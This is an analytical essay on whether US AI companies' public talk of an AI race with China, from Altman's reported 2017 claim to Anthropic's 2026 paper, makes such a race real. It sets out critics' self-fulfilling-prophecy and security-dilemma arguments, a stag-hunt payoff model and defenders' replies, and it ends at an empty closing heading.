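# Whether US AI Companies' Talk of a Race With China Makes the Race Real

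## What AI companies have said about China, and what critics say it causes

In March 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American AI industry was approaching artificial general intelligence and faced a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that with the right policies, American AI would continue to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Those policies included relief from state AI laws and a copyright rule that would let developers keep training models on protected work.

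Since about 2017, executives of US AI companies have told officials and the public that the US and China are in a contest for advanced AI that one side will win and the other lose. Such public claims can fairly be called race rhetoric. Critics say that these claims overstate what China is doing, and that repeating them may bring about the race they describe, because Chinese leaders will feel obliged to match an American effort aimed at them. Critics also say that the rhetoric leaves little room for the two countries to work together on safety. Defenders reply that the rivalry predates the rhetoric and that an authoritarian government with the best AI would be dangerous. In their view, Beijing watches American capabilities and chip restrictions and pays little attention to what Americans write about AI.

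### Terms the argument depends on

AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. AGI could lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. If this happened quickly, it might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could dominate all rivals for good. Rendall and colleagues also cite people who doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence,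 and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead soon after it opens.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. American companies design the most capable chips, so the US government can ration them in a way it cannot ration talent or ideas. It does so through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Leadership in AI can also mean leading in diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary industries and services, rather than reaching AGI first. A country could do well at diffusion without having the best models. AI Plus, the Chinese government's 2025 programme for putting AI to use across the economy and public services, is a diffusion policy.

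Critics rely mainly on two ideas from social science that are easy to confuse. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. This can happen even if nobody says anything false. A self-fulfilling prophecy starts with a false belief, which leads people to act in ways that make it true. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the idea in a 1948 essay. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to take their money out.

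Merton also noticed that the person who spread the rumour can now point to the closed bank as proof of having been right. Any argument about China and AGI has the same problem. If Beijing announced a crash programme, the companies would say they had warned of it and the critics would say the warnings had caused it, and the announcement alone would not be enough to tell which side was right.

### The record from 2017 to 2026

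In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles took notice at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the AI contest at least as consequential as the space race, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer.

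That same year Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. Liu and *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) both repeat this account from *The New Yorker*. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is the most specific claim about China that any AI executive is known to have made. It is also among the hardest to check, because Altman made it in private and the public learned of it only years later, through the magazine.

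In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), publicly made a much weaker claim. Senators had called him to testify after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that if Congress restricted American work on technologies like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was talking about commercial technology and regulation, years before senators discussed AGI in hearings.

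AI companies' language about China hardened in 2024. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, reviewed two years of statements from the leading AI companies and their investors and saw a shift from talk of benefits for all of humanity to talk of a zero-sum contest between nations. In June, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay, "Situational Awareness", arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. In July, Altman argued in a *Washington Post* opinion piece that the world could have AI led by the United States and its allies or AI led by authoritarians, and that "there is no third option". Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*, reports that Altman cited China's 2030 target and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would "become the ruler of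 the world". Altman wanted a US-led coalition with better security around its AI, far more data centres and power plants, and a common policy on export controls and foreign investment. He also wanted new ways of setting global norms, and suggested the body that coordinates internet addresses as one model.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in October with "Machines of Loving Grace", which described an "entente" strategy he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. Allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then use military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's economic benefits as a carrot to bring other countries over to the democratic side. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan was against America's own security interests,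 and added that some people who discussed it privately called it "crush China".

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code below linked to a letter about China's rapidly growing capabilities and a five-point plan for winning.

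Two months later, OpenAI sent the White House a submission that listed China's strategic advantages. These included an authoritarian state's power to marshal money and energy, but also the laws of individual American states. OpenAI argued that those laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so each of the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures that year risked giving China a small advantage. It argued similarly that copyright limits would hold back only Americans, because Chinese developers would train on protected material whatever the law said. It also cited China as the reason to build more data centres and to put AI into government offices faster. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one supporting every proposal. OpenAI was fairly restrained about the state of the contest. It said that America still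 led, though by a narrowing margin, and judged R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released on inauguration day, to be at best level with several American models.

By then the companies were addressing politicians who already agreed with them. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the hearing as a sign of agreement between the parties. Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, opened with the statement that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. In another letter to the White House that October, OpenAI welcomed the plan's view that the American lead depended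 on chips, data, talent and energy.

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is the most fully argued company statement. Anthropic said American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and called for policies that could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argued that Chinese labs had the talent to keep up but lacked the compute, and that they stayed close by smuggling chips, renting banned chips in foreign data centres and using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It accused them of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic asked the US government to stop all three practices and to promote American AI abroad.

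Anthropic also makes a safety argument that OpenAI's 2025 submission lacks. If Chinese and American laboratories are nearly level, Anthropic says, companies will skip precautions to release sooner, and governments will be afraid to regulate. It argues that a wide lead allows time for care and gives Washington its best chance of productive safety talks with Beijing. The company objects to the word "race", saying it gives "the false impression that there is a finish line", but some paragraphs later it describes the contest for AI leadership as "in large part a race for compute".

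Since then, people in the industry have called for different things. According to the timeline in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei called in late July 2026 for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China. A day later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development. Zuckerberg wrote in August of the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Amodei wrote about China again in a September essay. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

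### Who promoted the story, and what they wanted

The main study of this record is "When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces the race narrative from 2017 onward in newspaper advertisements, white papers, lobbying documents and congressional testimony, and compares what each speaker said about China with what that speaker was asking for at the time. Liu's article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws heavily on the paper.

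They find that companies used the same story about a race with China to make different requests over time. Zuckerberg used it in 2018 to resist regulation. Defence contractors used it to argue for military spending. Scale AI's Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the US on AI. Scale and the data company Palantir both won large Pentagon contracts in these years, including a $249 million contract for Scale in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

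Under President Biden, the story became an argument for containing China. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Liu writes, officials grew more worried about AGI itself. They picked up the ideas, already circulating among AI researchers, that AGI was close, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever got there first would keep the advantage. Two Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had held with Biden's senior team "came back to China".

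Trump's officials kept describing AI as a race with China but reversed much of the policy. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to China building its own. Nvidia, which sells those chips, called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic and Nvidia therefore both cite the contest with China, Anthropic to argue for sending fewer chips there and Nvidia to argue for sending more. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the working rule in Washington to Liu: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In California, opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The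 venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, a 2025 chapter from a research group critical of the industry, describes a similar pattern using different cases. Industry invoked China to oppose a federal data protection law, then a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. From about 2023, it invoked China mainly to argue for subsidies, public investment and export controls. The institute adds that the rhetoric has also hurt some companies considerably. Nvidia and the software company Oracle were deeply unhappy with the export rules that anti-China sentiment helped produce.

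All this is good evidence that the companies have an interest in warning about China, but much weaker evidence that the warnings are true or false, since a company can profit from a correct warning. Liu allows that some of the speakers are true believers, and Werner, who is critical of the rhetoric, reads the early writings of Altman and Amodei as showing a deep conviction that AI is a winner-takes-all game. Cases in which lobbyists mentioned China also don't show how much the mention helped them. That would take a comparison with similar lobbying that left China out, which Liu's article doesn't include. Transformer's funding is a smaller worry here than it might seem, because Liu discloses it and names the main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, among the organisations she says shaped Biden's policy.

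### Three claims that get run together

"Race" covers at least three claims: that the US and China compete in AI, that China is racing to AGI, and that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. Speakers switch between these claims, often within a sentence.

Almost everyone accepts that the United States and China compete in AI, and China's own 2017 plan is enough to show that some competition is real. Zuckerberg claimed only this in his 2018 testimony. People can believe it without believing that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong" while working for an administration whose AI plan opens with a race for dominance.

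The claim that China is racing to AGI is far stronger, and few executives have made it outright. Altman did in 2017, if the reporting is right. Aschenbrenner predicted it, saying that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually wake up to AGI. OpenAI's 2025 submission implies it in a sentence that describes American industry as approaching AGI and the party as determined to overtake it by 2030. A reader could easily conclude that Beijing plans to reach AGI by 2030, but the target in its 2017 plan is leadership in AI generally. Anthropic more carefully says that China has the only well-resourced laboratories outside America "chasing the frontier" and that the party badly wants to lead in AI, which leaves open whether Beijing has any plan for AGI specifically.

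Critics attack this claim hardest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. It describes the existing race to AGI as one between companies, mostly American ones. Rendall and colleagues (2026) are more cautious, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

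Aschenbrenner and Trump both claimed that the first to AGI wins everything, and Altman came close to saying so when he quoted Putin. Amodei's entente rests on a milder assumption, that a coalition with a big enough lead could set terms for everybody else. Anthropic disowned the idea of a finish line in 2026, but it described something similar when it argued that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead, and that the chance to secure one might come once in a generation.

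Of these claims, only the claim that China is racing to AGI could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. It would come true if Chinese leaders came to believe that the first to AGI wins everything, because a government that thinks second place means permanent subjection has every reason to race. Believing that the first to AGI wins everything cannot make it true, since that depends on how the technology behaves. Plain competition was already real.

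### The charge, taken apart

Critics usually present their case as a single argument. Werner writes of "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". A 2025 literature review by He and Heeks found that critics of the "AI cold war" idea argue it exaggerates China's capabilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and creates self-reinforcing militarisation. In June 2026 Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays against the zero-sum framing. According to the summary in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

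For Merton, accuracy at the outset was half the definition, so it cannot drop out so quickly. The charge contains four questions, and the answers need not agree:

1. Was the claim false when the companies made it?
2. Did Chinese decision-makers take it up?
3. Did they change course because of it?
4. Did cooperation on safety suffer?

Whether the claim was false depends on which claim and which year, since a statement that was wrong in 2017 might be right in 2026. The question is close to settled for Altman's 2017 briefing, because intelligence agencies looked for the project he described and found no evidence of it. This does not prove that there was no secret programme, but the burden of proof was on Altman, who said it existed and used it to argue for funding.

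The prophecy can fulfill itself only if Chinese officials come to believe that AGI decides who rules the world, because only that belief gives them the motive to race. They could read every word that Altman and Amodei publish and still treat it as salesmanship, or as proof of American hostility.

Showing that China changed course is even harder, because it requires knowing what Beijing would have done anyway. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Werner lists the fund among China's retaliations for American restrictions, but she also notes that it was the third such round in a decade. Anthropic, arguing the other side, likewise says that China's big industrial programmes for chips began years before the export controls. American pressure could still have caused an existing policy to grow, but then the growth is what needs explaining.

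Race talk could harm safety cooperation even if nobody in Beijing believed it, because it may make it politically risky for American politicians to propose working with China at all. Transformer reports that conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 and called for international cooperation on AI. But if Anthropic is right that Beijing negotiates more seriously when it is behind, policies that the rhetoric helps pass could improve the prospects for talks.

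Critics are right to call the companies' claim of a race a self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's strict sense, only if the claim was false and Beijing changed course because of it. If the claim was roughly true and Beijing reacted to what America did about it, the situation is better described as a security dilemma, which is still dangerous. If the claim was false and Beijing did not react, the companies misled their own government but did not change China's policy.

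### Two routes from talk to race

American talk could have pushed China towards a race in two ways. The direct way is that Chinese leaders hear the talk and respond to it. Werner says that the companies are addressing American officials, but China is listening too. She argues that if China's leaders accept the premise that falling behind in AI means permanent subjugation, they can try to catch up or try to stop everyone. The second choice worries her more, since it might mean disrupting the production of advanced chips or moving against Taiwan.

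On the indirect route, the talk changes US policy and Chinese leaders respond to the policy, even if they have never read the companies' essays. Companies and their allies help persuade Washington that AI is a contest, Washington restricts chip sales, and Beijing invests heavily in its own chips and limits exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Werner treats the direct and indirect routes as parts of one feedback loop, and they may well be, but they leave different evidence. A direct response should follow prominent statements and borrow their vocabulary, so AGI should start to appear as the prize in Chinese documents. If the response is indirect, it should follow new restrictions and focus on what they restrict, mainly chips.

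Timing is a problem for the indirect route when the charge is against the AI companies in particular. The Biden administration imposed its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Altman's opinion piece, Amodei's entente proposal, the Scale AI advertisement and both OpenAI letters all came later, so none of them can have caused the original controls. Earlier industry voices might have contributed, most plausibly Schmidt's commission. But Liu, citing *WIRED*, traces the key work on the controls to a handful of people who had passed through a Georgetown University think tank and the White House science office, at least one of whom had come from academic research on existential risk. The companies' statements could have affected only the later tightening of the controls, their enforcement, and the resistance to loosening them.

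The two routes also have different implications for American executives. If Beijing reacts to their words, they could help by choosing milder ones. But if it reacts to chip controls, milder words change very little while the same executives keep asking for the controls. In its 2026 paper, for example, Anthropic drops the language of a finish line, professes respect for the Chinese people and supports safety talks, but it also asks for tighter restrictions on China's access to compute than any then in force.

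## The case that race talk creates the race

Two Cambridge University researchers were already worried about race rhetoric in November 2017, a few months after China published its plan to lead the world in AI. Their paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), examined the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of an actual one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They thought the story had some basis, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitious goals. But they asked what AI researchers could do about the rhetoric, and looked for other ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage cooperation.

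Race rhetoric can do harm in the US even if nobody in China hears it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for what happens when officials and companies present safety rules as helping a foreign rival. Senator Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". A legislature that accepts this argument will pass fewer rules whether or not China is racing.

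In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race presents China and the United States as opposed civilisations, which makes a peaceful arrangement between them hard to imagine, and that it revives old European and American fears of being overrun or controlled by China. Her argument helps explain why audiences accept claims about China on thin evidence. It doesn't show that any particular claim is false, since an accurate warning about Chinese AI could draw on the same prejudices.

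The more serious charge is that the talk produces an actual race, and for that to happen China has to respond.

### An audience the companies were not addressing

Werner explains the companies' strong language with securitisation, an idea from international relations. A speaker securitises an issue by presenting it as a threat to a group's survival, so that measures that would normally look extreme seem necessary. This works only if the audience accepts the claim. For American AI companies the audience is Washington, and Werner thinks warning about China is nearly the only way left to get both parties to spend public money. She says climate investment needed the same argument. She also notes that Altman seems to use "we" in his *Washington Post* piece to mean both himself and the United States.

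An executive can use this language for purely domestic reasons, but the claim that whoever leads in AI will rule permanently is at least as alarming to the country that is behind. Werner says that if Chinese leaders believed it while America was restricting China's access to chips, they would fear "another century of humiliation", a reference to the period when foreign powers dominated China.

Werner expects China to respond worse to a large American lead than the lead's supporters do. They tend to expect that China, once clearly beaten, will negotiate and accept a share of the benefits. In her view, peace between the great powers since 1945 has depended on each believing that the others could not achieve dominance, or had too little reason to try. If a government comes to believe that a rival is about to achieve it, attacking first can start to seem defensible. Theft is a less drastic response,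 and Werner doubts that private companies could fully protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a determined state, even with government help. A frightened China might therefore race partly by stealing, which would shrink the lead that the rhetoric was meant to protect.

Werner shares the belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, and she says race rhetoric would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed and moving as fast as it could while Washington lagged behind. In August 2024 she judged China to be about a year behind. The gap has narrowed since, which weakens that part of her case. But America is still ahead, and a narrower gap between the best models doesn't by itself show that the Chinese government has committed to AGI.

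### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI at the top of its annual list of recommendations. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report the same day for Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending that America race to build it. Lovely found no evidence in it for Helberg's statement. He also found that the commission defined AGI both as matching human ability and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which left the programme's goal unclear. He asks why, if Helberg had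 solid evidence, none of it got into such a long report, though he doesn't claim that China was definitely not rushing to build AGI.

The commission may have had secret intelligence, though it could have said so. The recommendation matters to the critics' case because it came from a body that Congress set up. A Chinese official might dismiss an essay by Altman as advertising, but would find it harder to dismiss a formal proposal that Congress fund a race. Lovely points out that the US had a government commission publicly asking for this and China did not.

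The commission's choice of model was also unfortunate. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on historical arms races, says that Germany decided against a comparable project in 1942. Lovely compares the AGI claims to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

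### What the "fiction" is

The US–China race is largely a fiction, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes this judgement, which he made in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", published as a book chapter in 2026. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

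Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts more of the theory behind the race than his title suggests. He finds it plausible that AI will eventually let the leader make its advantage permanent, but he considers it a fiction that China is running the same race. Someone who agrees with him about China, but thinks the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything, has a strong reason to keep China from adopting that belief.

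Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries about leaders who disagree over what the technology is. Some will want their country to win a race to AGI because they expect permanent superiority. Others will think this is fantasy, yet support many of the same policies because AI is an important industry and relations with the other country are bad. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held very different ideas of what the bomb could do. The same confusion could arise between countries, because a government that buys chips and builds data centres for ordinary economic reasons looks a lot like one preparing for superintelligence when seen from outside.

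### The mechanism as a game

Almost any rivalry can be described as a feedback loop, so the conditions for this one need to be spelled out. Suppose that the United States and China each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets an illustrative payoff of 4. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, because both pay for the race and risk war or disaster, and neither gets ahead. The table lists the American payoff first.

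| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If a country is sure the other will hold back, it does best to hold back too, since 4 is more than 3. If it is sure the other will race, it should race, since 2 is more than 0. Each outcome is therefore stable once both sides expect it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

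Usually neither country is sure what the other will do. Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back then earns 4*p* on average, and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Holding back therefore earns more than racing only if *p* is above 2/3. At 80 per cent, holding back earns 3.2 and racing earns 2.8. At 50 per cent, holding back earns 2 and racing earns 2.5.

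Saying "China is racing" lowers *p*. Suppose Washington thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of Chinese restraint, and then a commission persuades it that the chance is only 50 per cent. Washington now does better by racing, although nothing in China has changed. Beijing sees this, concludes that American restraint is unlikely, and races as well. Each ends up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4, and can cite the other's programme as proof that its suspicions were right. Merton's bank works the same way, since leaving your money in makes sense only as long as you expect most other depositors to leave theirs.

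Saying "winner takes all" raises the prize for racing alone. If that prize rises from 3 to 5, racing earns 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, while holding back still earns 4*p*. Racing is then ahead by 2 − *p*, which is at least 1, so it is the better choice even if the other country is certain to hold back. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both like less than mutual restraint. Both countries would race even if their diplomats reassured each other perfectly. With a smaller rise, to 3.5, holding back is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 80 per cent, and with a rise to 4, only if *p* is 100 per cent.

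A race can start even if only one side believes in the larger prize. If Washington thinks that racing alone is worth 5, it will race whatever China does. Beijing may still value the prize at 3, but since Washington is sure to race, Beijing gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So Chinese leaders could think that American ideas about AGI are overblown and still use them to predict what America will do.

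That result depends on scoring being left behind as 0. Suppose Beijing thinks it could let the Americans go first and copy them a few years later at much lower cost. Being left behind might then be worth 2.5, and Beijing would do better to let America race alone. The physicist Steve Hsu met Chinese investors, researchers and officials in 2024 and found a "quiet confidence" of this kind, according to a comment by the essayist Gwern that Lovely reprints. American racing will set off Chinese racing only if Chinese leaders think that coming second would be very bad for China.

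### What the game leaves out

The game treats each country as a single player with two choices. But American AI companies are racing one another for customers and staff, and they would do much of this even if nobody mentioned China. If American restraint was never likely, race rhetoric did less to cause the race. China could also push hard on diffusion while paying little attention to AGI, which doesn't fit either choice. And both countries choose again every year, after seeing some of what the other did.

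*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model of two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence or pause. One state can be ahead of the other, and the states may be unsure whether superintelligence is possible. The advantage of winning ranges from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a catastrophe can harm a state more than a safe victory would benefit it.

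This produces four situations. In "Preemption", which is most common when the two states are nearly level, the only stable outcome is a race. In "Trust", both prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will cheat, much as in the stag hunt above. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard keeps going, hoping to overtake it. In "Safe Harmony", both states fear losing control of superintelligence so much that each prefers to pause. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain, and so does moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

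The companies' usual claims push towards a race on several of these points. "Winner takes all" raises the prize, "China is close behind" shrinks the gap, and "AGI is nearly here" removes doubt. But the companies also warn of danger. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and in this model a greater fear of catastrophe makes pausing more attractive. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the risks they perceive, and think those perceptions are shifting in favour of a pause. If American statements do influence Beijing, these warnings should influence it too.

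### Whether there is a prize

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), Graylin goes further than Ó hÉigeartaigh and doubts that there is a prize to win. Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who spent 35 years working on technology businesses in China and the US, says the race has no finish line and AI leads don't last. Even America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. By his figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening chip controls. He adds that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. He therefore thinks a country gains more from putting AI to use than from briefly having the best model.

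This is good evidence about the market for AI models but weaker evidence about decisive strategic advantage, because people were still directing most of the research that produced these models. The winner-takes-all argument concerns a later stage, when AI does the research and a small lead might grow instead of shrinking. Past leads lasted a few months, but that doesn't settle how long a lead at that stage would last.

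Gwern's objection applies even if the lead lasts a while. If America got AGI a year before China, it could use the year to sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, pay China to stop, or simply enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that the people urging a race have chosen any of these, and adds that an American success would show every other country that AGI could be built and give them all a reason to hurry. Graylin similarly says that unless America is willing to launch an all-out first strike with an untested system, its military advantage could be gone within weeks or months.

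Graylin also uses the stag hunt, but in his version the stag is superintelligence and the hares are practical uses of AI. America hunts the stag alone and risks going hungry, while China steadily collects hares. He wants both countries to hunt hares for now and go after the stag together later, when they understand the dangers better. The comparison only works if no country can catch the stag alone, and people who want to race believe one can.

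He concedes that the national security side is closer to a prisoner's dilemma played many times. He recommends playing that game tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. This can work well when each player can see the other's moves. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and a state that can't tell whether its rival has cheated doesn't know what to copy.

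In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, Graylin calls the argument that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". He says China already regulates AI more heavily than the US or Europe, and that its regulator has checked more than 700 models before release. This is a good answer to the claim that safety rules would hand China the lead. But it doesn't show that China would restrain research on more powerful models if America did, since a government can inspect every chatbot before release and still want to have the best one.

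### What a real race would cost

Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might bring global dominance but argue that racing for it would still be a mistake. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A race would also make war more likely. The two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead and both enter a crisis expecting to win. Fear of sudden defeat could also make each quicker to strike. Finally, people could lose control of the technology. Building AGI without much care is faster than building it safely, so a close race leaves less time for safety research. It also gives both sides reasons to keep their work secret.

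Some of the best-known advocates of competing with China have described the last danger themselves. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had both spent years urging Washington to outspend China on military AI. In a 2025 strategy paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

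Aschenbrenner had already argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to get safety right, and can then negotiate a worldwide safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a great deal: that China would let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, that America could then pressure or disarm China at a bearable cost, and that the American government would want to spend its lead on safety. They see little sign of that willingness in the Trump administration. They add that superintelligence under American control could help a dictator at home.

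US chip policy complicates one part of the critics' argument. Washington has loosened its chip controls several times, and it let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government certain that the first country to build superintelligence would win everything would probably not do this. Chinese leaders trying to guess whether America is racing have therefore received mixed signals, from these policies as well as from the rhetoric.

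### Who gains from saying it

Rendall and colleagues connect the companies' lobbying with the political scientist Jack Snyder's work on groups that exaggerate foreign threats. Such groups stand to gain from competitive policies and have information that outsiders lack, which makes them hard to correct. AI companies fit the first part of this description well. Transformer adds some individual cases to its record of lobbying. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay. The fund invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Helberg, the commissioner who said that China was racing, advises the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon, and now serves in Trump's State Department.

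The companies' profit motive doesn't make their claims false, since people can profit from a correct warning, but it does affect how much we can learn from their statements. If a company would tell Congress that China is racing whether or not it was true, its saying so is no reason to believe it more, and the listener has to look for evidence elsewhere.

The second part of Snyder's argument concerns access to information. The companies know far more than outsiders about what their own models can do and how soon better ones might arrive, but they have no comparable knowledge of what China's leaders intend. When an executive says both that AGI is close and that Beijing means to get there first, the executive's expertise on the first claim makes the second seem more credible, even though the executive may know no more about Beijing's intentions than a careful newspaper reader. Intelligence agencies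 and people who study Chinese policy are better sources on those intentions, and the agencies found nothing to support Altman's claim in 2017.

Critics of race talk have interests too. Graylin's long career in business between the US and China might incline him to favour good relations, but neither his career nor Aschenbrenner's fund shows that either man is wrong.

### What has to be true of China

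The critics' argument works only if Chinese leaders were not already racing. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay sceptical of the case for racing, reports that advocates most often defend racing by saying that China would race whatever America did. If they are right, *p* was close to zero from the start. America would have got 0 by holding back, and the companies would have been telling Washington something true and useful.

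The argument also requires that Chinese leaders were on a course that didn't lead to a race for AGI, and that something Americans said or did moved them off it. The critics mostly reason from what a sensible government would do. Werner describes the "logical response" of leaders who accept the companies' premise, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold.

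## The case for the race framing

Defenders of race rhetoric do not all believe that China is racing to AGI. Some defend the rhetoric as an accurate warning that officials need to hear. Others say that an authoritarian state with the best AI would be dangerous whatever it plans today, that a lead gives America time to make AI safe, or that Beijing negotiates seriously only with a stronger rival. Many also think the two countries would be rivals no matter how American executives spoke. Proof that Beijing had never had an AGI programme would weaken the claim that the rhetoric is accurate, but it would not refute most of the other arguments.

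### An accurate warning

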